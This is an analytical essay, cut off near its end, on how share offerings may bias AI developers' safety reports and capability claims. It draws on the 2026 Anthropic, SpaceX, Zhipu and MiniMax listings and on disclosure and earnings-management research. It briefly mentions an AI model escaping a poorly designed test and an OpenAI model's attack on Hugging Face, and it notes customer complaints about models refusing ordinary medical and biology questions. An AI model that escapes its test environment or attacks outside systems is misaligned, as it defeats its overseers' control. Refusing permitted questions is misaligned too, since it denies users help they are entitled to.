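# How share offerings could distort AI companies' safety reports and capability claims

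## What a share offering involves and what AI developers publish about safety

An initial public offering (IPO), also called a listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company describes itself to buyers in a prospectus, investment banks known as underwriters find the buyers, and the shares then trade on a stock exchange. A listed company can later sell more new shares in a seasoned offering. Unlisted companies raise money privately in funding rounds. All of these are capital market events. A company that is about to sell shares has more reason than usual to look good, so accounting researchers have studied for decades what such companies do to their profits, publicity and warnings about risk.

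Two Chinese developers of large language models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed in the United States in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November, while OpenAI postponed its listing. Unlike retailers or banks, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, publish reports on how dangerous their products might be and what they have done about it. They also make capability claims, which are public statements about what their AI can do now or will do later. Both the reports and the claims are relevant to what the shares are worth, but an ordinary buyer cannot check them.

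### From the confidential draft to the first day of trading

A company planning to list its shares in the United States can start by confidentially sending the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a draft of its registration statement, Form S-1, which contains the prospectus. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had done so. In a notice of a few sentences, it gave no price or number of shares and described the filing as an option to go public after the SEC completed its review. SEC staff review the draft and ask for missing figures or clearer explanations, and the company responds with revised drafts. It can still abandon the offering without the public having seen any of them. No shares are being sold in the offering at this stage, but people who hold shares or options from earlier funding rounds already gain on paper if investors come to expect a high price.

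SEC staff check whether the document discloses what the law requires, but they do not vouch for its contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has almost the same sentence.

SpaceX filed publicly on May 20 and Anthropic on October 26. These filings gave outsiders their first chance to read each company's accounts, business description and risk factors, which set out what could go wrong for investors. Both left the price and the number of shares blank. Investors had little time to read them before the companies set their prices, 22 days for SpaceX and 23 for Anthropic. The SEC had received Anthropic's first draft 21 weeks before the public filing.

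The roadshow takes place within those weeks. Executives and underwriters present the company to large investors in a round of meetings and collect orders. Anthropic opened its roadshow on November 10, offering 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). On November 18, it priced the offering at $83 a share and enlarged it to 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, compared with the roughly $61 billion it would have raised with the original number of shares at the middle of the first price range. All of the added shares were new shares sold by the company.

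Each extra dollar on the offer price brought in about $956 million for Anthropic before fees, and about $24 million for the existing shareholders who sold 23.6 million shares. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported the plan to let them sell. In SpaceX's offering the company sold all the shares, so no insider sold any in the IPO itself. The underwriters keep a discount on each share, which gives them an interest in a high price too. But they also have to keep the funds that buy from them happy, and those funds want a low price.

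If the share price rises once trading starts, the company gets no more cash from the shares it has already sold. The gain goes to the investors who got shares at the offer price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). On 980 million shares, that is a paper gain of about $14 billion in a day. MiniMax's shares closed their first day at HK$345, against an offer price of HK$165, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Company MiniMax Sees Share Price Double on Day of IPO*. The buyers' paper gain of roughly HK$5.3 billion was larger than the sum MiniMax had raised.

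The table shows the four listings. SpaceX's terms come from its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and its first-day close comes from Michigan Public (2026). The details for Zhipu, whose registered name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, come from the underwriters' lawyers, Baker McKenzie (2026), and The Standard's *Chinese tech companies led by Zhipu AI climb in Hong Kong debut*. MiniMax's terms come from DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*.

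| Company | Dates | Shares and offer price | Raised | First-day change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu | Listed January 8, 2026 | 37.4 million at HK$116.20 | HK$4.3 billion (about $560 million) | +13% |
| MiniMax | Prospectus December 31, 2025; listed January 9, 2026 | 29.2 million at HK$165 | HK$4.8 billion (about $619 million) | +109% |
| SpaceX | Public filing May 20, 2026; priced June 11; listed June 12 | 555.6 million at $135 | $75 billion | +19% |
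| Anthropic | Draft June 1, 2026; public filing October 26; priced November 18; listed November 19 | 980 million at $83 | $81.3 billion | +17% |

These sums exclude the underwriters' option to buy extra shares at the offer price, up to 15% more in the two American offerings. With those shares, SpaceX's total came to $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's underwriters used their option in full, so its total was about $93.5 billion.

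### Lock-ups and later offerings

Most insiders sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for a set period after the offering, so their gain depends on the price when the lock-up ends.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Four more batches, of 303 to 353 million shares each, become available for sale between December 15 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion shares follow on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. At the offer price, those would be worth about $141 billion, far more than the IPO raised. Further releases follow later earnings reports over the next year. Holders may keep their shares, but the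 schedule gives many people a stake in how the market receives the first annual results. The motive to make the company look good therefore continues after the listing, and for employees it may well be stronger a few months later.

In Hong Kong, the lock-ups on cornerstone investors (large buyers who commit to an IPO in advance) expired in early July. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell by about half in the two weeks to June 12, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). Zhipu's shares had climbed so far beforehand that the approaching expiry probably doesn't fully explain their fall. When Zhipu's lock-up expired, its shares rose 13% because most of the cornerstone investors had pledged to keep their shares, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026).

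On July 9 Zhipu announced a seasoned offering, and four days later it completed the sale of 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion). Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) puts the new shares at about 4% of the enlarged company. At January's offer price, raising the same amount would have taken some 270 million new shares, when only 446 million existed. A high share price thus lets a company raise more in a later offering while existing shareholders give up less of the company. Zhipu also needed the money, having spent HK$4.6 billion of the HK$4.9 billion its IPO had raised after costs. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) had reported in June that the company was considering a sale after its shares had risen around 2,000%, and mentioned that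 the abilities of its latest model had "shocked" one American technology executive. People's opinions of a model can therefore quite directly affect how much a share sale raises.

MiniMax followed within days. It sold 35.6 million shares at HK$268 for HK$9.5 billion and issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, according to MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate*. That used up 88% of the new shares its shareholders had authorised. In August the board asked them for a fresh authorisation because, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), waiting for the next annual meeting might mean missing "favourable fund-raising windows". On June 1, Zhipu's board had proposed a second listing, in Shanghai, in *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing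 on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026). For developers that spend this fast, most of the year may fall "before an offering".

### What developers publish about safety

Frontier developers publish four main kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a standing policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Periodic risk reports assess the danger from the company's models as a whole. Incident reports describe something that went wrong, such as Anthropic's 2026 account of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

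Anthropic has two safety frameworks, and a listing could affect them differently. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on its commitments, describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. That policy dates from 2023, and the company revised it in February 2026. Anthropic uses the Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and with other regulation. The voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic can rewrite the voluntary policy at any time, but the law limits how much it can cut from the compliance framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, publish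 a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

Management writes both a company's accounts and its safety documents, but outsiders can check the accounts more thoroughly. The law requires a listed company to follow common accounting standards and to have an independent firm audit its annual figures. The auditors can demand invoices, contracts and bank records, and they give a formal opinion on whether the statements are fair. With safety documents, the developer largely chooses its own tests and thresholds, and outsiders see less. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, shares it with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and has independent outside parties review it. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so they should not gain from a high share price. Government institutes in Britain and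 the United States and the nonprofit METR have also tested Anthropic's models. But outside evaluators work through the company's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, while Anthropic runs its internal evaluations on its own infrastructure. Testing through the API is a reasonable way to find out how a model behaves, but it does not show testers which internal results the company left out.

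Some of an AI company's financial dealings go through checks that have no equivalent for system cards. For example, MiniMax wanted to raise its 2026 spending limit with Alibaba's cloud business from $115 million to $300 million. Because Alibaba indirectly owns about 11% of MiniMax, Hong Kong's rules required independent shareholders to approve the increase. An independent adviser wrote them a letter on the terms, and a director who works for Alibaba abstained from the board vote. The auditors must also confirm every year that the dealings kept to the agreed terms.

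The audit also covers only part of an offering document. It checks the financial statements but not management's description of what the models can do and how safe they are. Zhipu's July notice assigns 55% of the net proceeds to research and lists "rigorous safety governance" and the hiring of alignment staff among the purposes, along with AI that trains other AI. It gives no separate sum for safety, so a shareholder could not later tell whether the company had spent the money as it said it would.

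### Three kinds of distortion

A company can make itself look better than it is by making false statements, such as booking a sale that never happened or publishing a test score that the test did not produce. Some record contradicts each false statement, and a person with the authority to obtain that record can prove the statement false, so audits suit this problem fairly well.

**Selective true statements** are harder to catch because each one is accurate. A developer might run twelve evaluations and publish the eight that went well, or announce a strong benchmark result during the roadshow and a worrying safety result after the shares have been priced. To detect this, a reviewer needs a full list of the evaluations the developer ran and when it had the results. Some selection is unavoidable, since no system card can include everything, and a developer may have good reasons to withhold details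 that would help someone build a weapon. Omissions are suspicious when they tend to skew the picture in the same direction and cluster around a share sale.

The remaining possibility is that a company **changes its conduct for the sake of the report**. Accountants call this real activities management. For example, a company cuts research spending in the year of its offering, and its profit really does rise. The accounts are accurate, so the auditor has nothing to object to. An AI developer could do the same by dropping a test it expects to go badly, or by raising the threshold at which its framework demands stronger safeguards and then truthfully reporting that the new model complies. Checking the report more closely would not reveal the change. The evidence has to come from what the company did in earlier years, or from what similar developers did when they had no shares to sell.

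Even then, motive is hard to determine. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy a few months before it submitted its draft to the SEC, and says the revision reflects its current understanding of AI and catastrophic risk. The dates are equally consistent with that explanation and with the offering having influenced the revision. An offering can also improve a company's conduct. Zhipu, for example, could end up with more alignment researchers even if it hired them mainly because they look good in an offering document.

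## Why selling shares gives a company a reason to bias its reports

Investors cannot see a manager's motives, but economists have worked out how much exaggeration a given motive should produce. In their simplest model, a manager knows the truth, can exaggerate it but loses something by doing so, and gains when the share price rises.

### How far a manager exaggerates

The true value, s, could be a year's profit or a score on a test. The manager reports s + b, where b is the bias. Each extra unit reported raises the share price by β, and the manager puts weight x on the price. Exaggerating brings the manager a penalty of c·b²/2, which covers things such as the effort of arranging the numbers and the risk of a lawsuit. Because b is squared, the penalty is slight for small exaggerations but grows quickly as they get larger.

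A little more bias raises the price by β per unit, which is worth xβ to the manager, and adds cb per unit to the cost. The manager keeps going until the two are equal, so:

b = xβ/c

If β = 0.5 and c = 2, a manager with x = 1 exaggerates by 0.25, and an offering that raises x to 4 increases the bias to 1.0. Doubling c to 4 halves both figures if β stays the same. Legal liability and outside audits work largely by raising c. The formula does not include the truth, s, so in this model a company with excellent results exaggerates as much as one with poor results.

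*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the theory, gives several reasons why managers care about the current share price even at the expense of the company's future. They may leave before long-term results are known, so their pay cannot easily depend on those results. The company may also plan to sell new shares or use them to pay for acquisitions. An offering therefore makes the current price unusually important to managers, and it remains important after the listing to employees who cannot sell until a lock-up ends.

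### Why exaggeration survives suspicious buyers

Buyers know that a company selling shares has a reason to bias its reports. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may try to mislead the market even when they cannot systematically fool it. Many economists used to think such managers would not bother trying, and so saw little to worry about.

Suppose buyers know that x is 4, β is 0.5 and c is 2, so they work out that the bias is 1.0 and subtract it. A company whose true figure is 3 reports 4, and buyers correctly read this as 3. The exaggeration fools nobody and lowers the manager's payoff by 1.0. But if the manager honestly reports 3, buyers still subtract 1.0 and read it as 2. The price falls by 0.5, which at a weight of 4 lowers the manager's payoff by 2.0. Honesty avoids only the 1.0 loss from exaggerating, so the manager exaggerates. Everyone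 would be better off with honest reports and trusting buyers, but once buyers trusted the reports, a manager could gain by exaggerating. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, and economists call it signal-jamming.

Stein's own model concerns real activities management. Managers raise this year's earnings by giving up larger earnings next year, for example by skipping an investment that outsiders cannot see. If r is the return shareholders require, managers who ignore the share price will give up at most 1 + r dollars next year for an extra dollar now. Managers who are about to sell a fraction π of their shares will give up as much as

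(1 + r)(1 + πα/r)/(1 − π)

where α is the weight that buyers put on current earnings when they forecast future ones. With r at 10%, π at 10% and α at 0.5, this comes to $1.83 instead of $1.10. Buyers price the shares correctly throughout, yet the company still loses the investments.

The pressure is weaker on start-ups. Their future depends on products they have not developed yet, so buyers learn little from current earnings and α is small. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces the $1.83 to $1.34. Frontier developers are similar, so they may put less effort into boosting current profits than a mature company would. But they should have the same incentive to boost whatever buyers do use to forecast, which is probably revenue growth and evidence of what their models can do. Stein also points out that expecting to issue shares later is enough to distort decisions now, so x may rarely be low for companies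 that raise money from investors as often as Zhipu and MiniMax.

### When buyers cannot tell how much the price matters

Buyers can subtract the right amount only if they know x. In Fischer and Verrecchia's 2000 model, as Nguyen explains in *Reporting Bias* (2015), only the manager knows x. Buyers know just its average and how widely it varies, so they subtract the average bias.

If β is still 0.5 and c is still 2, and buyers expect x to be 4, they subtract 1.0 from every report. A manager whose x is 6 exaggerates by 1.5, so 0.5 of the exaggeration goes uncorrected. A more scrupulous manager whose x is 1 exaggerates by only 0.25, so buyers subtract 0.75 too much and the company looks worse than it is.

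Buyers respond by paying less attention to all reports, which lowers β. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, gives a simplified version of the result:

β = V/(V + (β/c)²X)

Here V is the variance of the companies' true values and X is the variance of x. As buyers become less sure about motives, X rises and β falls, so the price reflects less of what the company knows. The average bias also falls, because exaggeration now moves the price less. Small exaggerations therefore don't prove that reports are informative, since they may be small because buyers largely ignore the reports.

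Raising the penalty c also makes buyers trust reports more, which raises β and restores some of the temptation to bias them. If doubt about motives is the only reason β is 0.5 when c is 2, then doubling c raises β to about 0.68. At x = 4, the bias then falls by about a third, from 1.0 to 0.68, whereas it would have halved if β had stayed at 0.5. The higher penalty also makes reports more informative.

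Some evidence supports the part about motives. Jiang cites a study in which share prices responded more strongly to reported earnings after new American rules in 2006 made companies disclose more about how they paid their executives. The lock-up schedule in a prospectus may help buyers in a similar way, because they can see who can sell and when, but they learn much less from it about how a founder weighs the share price against safety.

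Nguyen also finds that being able to exaggerate benefits managers, on average, only if buyers are quite unsure whether management wants the share price to go up or down. Before an offering, almost every manager wants it to go up, so a company about to sell shares would usually do better if it could bind itself to honest reporting. This gives it a reason to pay for a credible auditor.

### What silence should reveal

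A company can also withhold a bad result instead of exaggerating. Grossman and Milgrom argued in 1981 that this should not work. Suppose every developer has taken the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and higher scores meaning a safer model. If only developers above 0.9 publish, buyers assume that a silent one scored 0.45 on average, so every silent developer above 0.45 has a reason to publish. Once they do, the average among the silent ones falls to 0.225, so more of them publish, and this continues until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that no other outcome is stable under these assumptions.

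The assumptions are demanding. Published scores must be true, publishing must be free, and buyers must know that the developer has a score.

Verrecchia's 1983 model drops the assumption that publishing is free, perhaps because rivals learn something from the details. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and publishing costs a developer 0.1, the developer withholds any score below 0.2, which is twice the cost. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains that buyers then can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or has good news that isn't good enough to justify the cost. Developers do face such costs, because details of a dangerous-capability test can help competitors. A developer with a bad result can also use these costs as a respectable excuse for withholding it.

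Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered information that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In his model, buyers do not know whether a company has a result, and a company without one cannot prove that it has none. Suppose half of all developers hold a test result, and those who scored below 0.41 keep quiet. The silent group then contains developers with no result, who average 0.5, and developers hiding one, who average 0.21. Weighted by their numbers, the group averages 0.41. Buyers therefore value a silent developer at 0.41, so a developer with a lower score does better by keeping quiet. The table gives the same calculation for higher chances of holding a result.

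| Chance that a developer holds a result | It withholds results below | Share of silent developers that are hiding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

The share of developers who hide a result is almost the same in both rows, about 21% in the first and 22% in the second. But the hidden results are worse in the second row, and buyers have much better reason to distrust silence. Buyers therefore undervalue the developers who really have no result, pricing them at 0.24 when they are worth 0.5 on average.

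A developer with bad news therefore gains from keeping outsiders unsure about which tests it has run. It could also choose not to run a test. Dye's model leaves out this option because chance determines who has a result. Rules requiring developers to run particular tests would prevent both, at least for those tests.

Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug trials better than profit forecasts, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a trial has produced results, whereas a company always knows something about its earnings. Safety testing looks more like a drug trial. Smith also cites evidence that managers publish unfavourable forecasts more often than these models can explain, possibly because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. AI developers publish bad news too, as Anthropic did with its account of the cybersecurity incidents. The models are better at explaining which results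 a company would be tempted to hide than at predicting how often it hides them.

### Evidence of danger can move the price either way

These examples assumed that investors treat a high safety score as good news, but they might not. Suppose s instead measures how dangerous a model turned out to be in testing. If investors mainly expect regulation, lawsuits and delayed releases, evidence of danger lowers the share price and β is negative. If they mainly take it as proof that the model is powerful, β is positive. With x = 4 and c = 2, a β of −0.5 leads the developer to understate the danger by 1.0, and a β of +0.5 leads it to overstate the danger by 1.0. Theory alone cannot settle the direction of the bias, and the two effects could nearly cancel. If they contribute +0.6 and −0.5 to β, the bias is only 0.2, even in the middle of an offering.

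How a company's interest in its share price biases its reports probably depends on the kind of danger. A model that finds software flaws that experts missed looks valuable. If a model breaks out of a test because its developer set the test up badly, it also looks powerful, but the developer looks careless. A company that wants a high share price therefore has a reason to publicize the discovery of flaws and play down the escape.

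Developers also have more than one audience. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes both companies as trying to convince investors that growth justifies their valuations while assuring regulators that they are being prudent. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, analysed a company whose financing contract is visible to both investors and a competitor. The competitor's reaction affects the company's profit, so the company has to consider what both will infer. The reasonable outcomes are often "pooling" ones, in which companies with different private information choose the same contract and observers learn nothing from the choice. The model concerns financing, but if the result carries over to safety reports, developers with very different test results might publish much the same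 cautious language.

Two other models are closer to the situation with safety reports. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which a company faces another party that may harm it after hearing very good news. In some equilibria, the company discloses only middling values. If that party is a regulator, an AI developer would publish results impressive enough for investors and withhold those alarming enough to bring restrictions. Verrecchia's survey covers models of statements that nobody can check, and in some of them a second audience makes the speaker more believable. A developer that exaggerates its AI model's power to investors also gives regulators a reason to act, which should restrain it somewhat.

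### Whether warnings are marketing

Public warnings from AI companies grew more dire in 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public. Stan reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) that in June both companies called for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released new flagship models and filed for IPOs within the same fortnight.

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their own work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) also argues that the warnings advertise the technology's power. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises, in Chinese, a discussion between two TechCrunch colleagues. Kirsten Korosec, an editor, thought many of those giving the warnings were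 sincerely worried, but that the warnings also signalled to investors how advanced the technology was. Sean O'Kane replied that recent incidents, such as an OpenAI model's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, did not look like polished publicity and suggested that some companies had not fully mastered their models.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the marketing explanation altogether, because company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell shares. But in the model's terms, it is evidence about s, and the dispute is partly about b. A company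 can sincerely believe a warning and still repeat it more often, or more vividly, when that helps the share price. Warnings are more convincing when they harm the people who give them. One researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives, and another TechCrunch editor, Anthony Ha, noted that this had hurt him professionally.

Other observers expect a listing to have the opposite effect. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that AI companies tone down their talk of danger as a listing approaches. Such talk appeals to people who want to feel they got in early, it says, but repels the corporate buyers a company needs once it has to show revenue. The site offers little evidence, but Axios describes a contrast that fits this argument. Anthropic, then close to its public filing, promoted updated models that would interrupt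 medical and biology questions 85% less often. OpenAI, which was further from listing, said its new model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and restricted the model's strongest capabilities to trusted testers. However, Anthropic's customers had been complaining about refusals, so it had a reason to make the change even without an offering.

If warnings are mainly marketing, they should grow stronger before an offering and weaker after the last insiders can sell. If a planned listing suppresses warnings, they should weaken before it. Warnings grew louder in September, weeks before Anthropic's public filing, which is evidence against a simple version of the suppression view. This does not establish that the warnings were marketing, because models were also becoming more capable and serious incidents had just occurred. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives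 unclear* (2026) gives the companies' political goals before the November midterm elections as another possible motive.

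## Shifting profit into the offering year

In theory, companies exaggerate most when they are about to sell shares. Accounting researchers have tested this mainly on reported profit, because they can compare it with the cash a company received.

### How a company borrows profit from next year

Profit and cash flow differ because accountants record a sale when the company delivers, even if the customer pays months later, and spread the cost of a machine over the years the company uses it. Accruals are the part of a year's profit that did not come in or go out as cash that year. They usually make profit a better guide than cash flow to how the business is doing. But many accruals depend on managers' estimates, which leaves room for earnings management, the use of accounting choices or business decisions to change reported profit.

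Suppose a software company takes in $10 million of cash each year and, if it kept honest accounts, would report a profit of $10 million both this year and next. It plans to list soon, so in December it records $2 million of revenue from a licence that does not start until January. The customer pays next year either way. Customers also owe the company $20 million at the end of the year. The company would normally expect 5% of such debts to go unpaid and count $1 million as a cost, known as a bad-debt allowance. This year it assumes 3% and counts only $600,000.

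| $ million | This year | Next year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest profit | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Licence booked early | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Smaller bad-debt allowance | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Reported profit | 12.4 | 7.6 | 20.0 |
| Cash from operations | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Accruals (profit minus cash) | +2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |

Next year the company cannot book the licence again, and it has to deduct the $400,000 that customers failed to pay. Its reported profit is 24% too high this year and then falls by 39%, though the business has not changed. To report $12.4 million again, it would have to bring forward $4.8 million of profit from the year after.

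Teoh, Wong and Rao (1998), in *Are Accruals during Initial Public Offerings Opportunistic?*, note that underwriters commonly set the offer price by applying a similar listed company's price-to-profit multiple. At 20 times profit, the extra $2.4 million adds $48 million to the company's value. An auditor who noticed the early licence would object, but the allowance is a matter of judgement, and auditors generally deferred to management on such items. American rules at the time also let a company going public change its accounting methods retroactively for every year in the prospectus, which made it easier to show rising profits.

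### Separating normal accruals from abnormal ones

High accruals do not prove that anyone manipulated anything. A growing company has more unpaid invoices and more stock in its warehouse, and both raise accruals. Researchers therefore estimate how large a company's accruals should be and treat the rest as abnormal. Most of them use a model that Jennifer Jones published in 1991 to test whether American companies had made their profits look worse while they were asking the government for protection from imports. It assumes that normal accruals depend on sales growth, which brings unpaid invoices and stock, and on property, plant and equipment, which bring depreciation:

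accruals/A = a(1/A) + b(ΔS/A) + c(P/A) + e

Here A is the company's total assets at the start of the year, ΔS is the change in its sales, P is the original cost of its property, plant and equipment, and e is the part left unexplained by the model. Dividing by A makes large and small companies comparable.

A company that has just listed rarely has enough past accounts for researchers to estimate a, b and c from its own history. They use other companies in the same industry and year instead, leaving out those that are selling shares themselves, and choose the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. They then put the listing company's own figures into the equation. In the modified Jones model, they first subtract the rise in unpaid invoices (ΔR) from the rise in sales, because a company can inflate sales by offering customers easy credit:

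expected accruals/A = a(1/A) + b((ΔS − ΔR)/A) + c(P/A)

Abnormal accruals are actual accruals minus expected ones. Many studies look only at current accruals, which come from short-term items such as invoices, stock and unpaid bills, because managers can adjust these more freely. These studies drop the term for property, plant and equipment.

Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, work through the calculation for Integrated Waste Services, which listed in May 1990. That year its sales rose from $11.3 million to $21.0 million and its unpaid invoices from $2.1 million to $6.0 million. Adding the changes in its other short-term assets and subtracting the changes in what it owed gives current accruals of $3.95 million, or 19.4% of the $20.4 million of assets it started the year with. The accounts of 21 other companies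 in its industry gave a = −0.014 and b = 0.121, so expected accruals were:

−0.014/20.375 + 0.121 × (9.767 − 3.837)/20.375 = 0.035

The abnormal part is therefore 0.194 − 0.035 = 0.159, or 15.9% of assets (about $3.2 million). The unmodified model would have given just under 14%.

Unpaid invoices rose from 19% to 28% of annual sales. The company may have booked sales early, or its new customers may have been slow to pay. The model cannot separate these explanations. Fast growth also raises the ratio, even if everyone pays on time, because more of the year's sales come late in the year.

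### What happened to companies with high accruals

Teoh and colleagues applied this method to 1,649 American IPOs from 1980 to 1992. They could not get enough accounts from before the listings, so they measured accruals in the financial year of the offering, which includes months before and after it. The median company had abnormal current accruals equal to 4.0% of assets in that year and 2.2% in the next. The figure was close to zero by the third year after the offering.

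They then sorted the companies into four equal groups by abnormal accruals, which were below −5% of assets in the most conservative group and above 18.5% in the most aggressive. They tracked each company's share price for about three years, starting a few months after the financial year ended so that investors could read the accounts first.

| Three-year return | Most conservative quartile | Most aggressive quartile | Gap (percentage points) |
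| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares bought and held | 38.9% | 14.0% | 24.9 |
| Bought and held, minus the market's return | −7.2% | −37.9% | 30.7 |
| Monthly returns added up, adjusted for market movements, company size and book value | −7.4% | −26.4% | 19.0 |

The paper's estimate of the gap is roughly 20%. The gap was 17.7 points in a regression that also controlled for the company's age, first-day share price rise, investment and other influences on returns. It was strong in seven of the twelve years compared, weak in four, and reversed in 1988, when few companies listed. Among companies worth more than $100 million in 1997 prices, the gap was only 6.8 points in buy-and-hold returns but still 21.6 points in summed monthly returns.

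This gap should not exist if buyers correct for exaggeration, as they do in Stein's model, so its presence suggests that they took the profits too much at face value. Companies with high abnormal accruals tend to have poor returns afterwards even without an offering. Teoh and colleagues attribute about 29% of the effect they predict for IPOs to this general pattern and the rest to something specific to IPOs. They also say that their evidence does not prove intent. Managers may have been sincerely too optimistic, or may have chosen to list when accruals happened to be high.

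The conservative companies also made about 20% more seasoned offerings within five years. Of the 412 companies in that quartile, 170 made 238 offerings, while 152 of the 412 aggressive companies made 199. The authors suggest that honest accounts may help a company when it needs to raise money again. The evidence is weak, because a difference as large as that between 170 and 152 companies would arise by chance about one time in five. The authors also think the benefit is too small to deter most companies from inflating their profits.

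Teoh, Wong and Rao tracked profits after 1,682 IPOs from 1980 to 1990, matching each company with one in the same industry that had a similar profit margin but was not listing. Over the next three years, the margins of the most aggressive quartile fell behind those of their matches by a cumulative 8.3% of sales at the median. The most conservative quartile did not fall behind. The aggressive companies' median cash flow was 24% of sales below that of their matches in the offering year, but less than 4% below by the third year after. Profits were falling as cash flow recovered, which is what happens when a company has taken profit early.

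Part of this follows from arithmetic, though. Profit is cash flow plus accruals, so if two companies have the same profit, the one with much higher accruals must have lower cash flow. A company that built up inventory ahead of a period of growth could also show weak cash flow at first and better later.

The bad-debt allowances are more direct evidence because they do not depend on the Jones model. In the offering year, the median listing company set aside 2.9% of what customers owed it, compared with 3.5% for its matches. The difference had mostly disappeared a year later, and by the fourth year the listed companies were setting aside slightly more. The companies with the highest abnormal accruals set aside the least in the offering year, but two years later they set aside more than those with the lowest. Most companies used the same depreciation method as their match, but among those that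 differed, 330 chose a method that raised profit and 237 chose one that lowered it. These choices were mostly within the rules. Only three of the 159 cases of alleged financial fraud that the SEC pursued between 1980 and 1985 involved companies in the sample.

### Whether buyers are fooled

Listed companies seem to behave similarly when they sell more shares. Rangan (1998) and Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998) both found unusually high accruals around these seasoned offerings. The accruals tended to reverse afterwards, and the companies with the highest abnormal accruals had the worst share returns. Both papers concluded that the inflated profits had misled investors.

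Shivakumar (2000), in *Do firms mislead investors by overstating earnings before seasoned equity offerings?*, also found inflated profits around these offerings, but concluded that investors infer the exaggeration and rationally correct for it when the company announces the sale. If he is right, new shareholders do not overpay, and managers inflate profits for the reason Stein gave. The poor returns of later years would then need another explanation.

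Shivakumar's argument is more plausible for seasoned offerings than for IPOs. Investors in a listed company can compare its latest accounts with years of earlier public ones. The prospectus for a 1980s IPO might contain only one to three years of accounts, and newspapers had usually written almost nothing about the company.

### Growth as the innocent explanation

Ball and Shivakumar (2008), in *Earnings quality at initial public offerings*, found that companies report more conservatively when they go public. They attribute this to closer scrutiny from auditors, boards, analysts, journalists, regulators and people who might sue. They also questioned the 1998 evidence on IPO returns and accruals. Ertimur, Sletten and colleagues (2017), in *When and Why do IPO Firms Manage Earnings?*, describe two of Ball and Shivakumar's objections.

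A company publishes its accounts for the year of its IPO after investors have paid the offer price, so inflating the profit in those accounts cannot raise that price.

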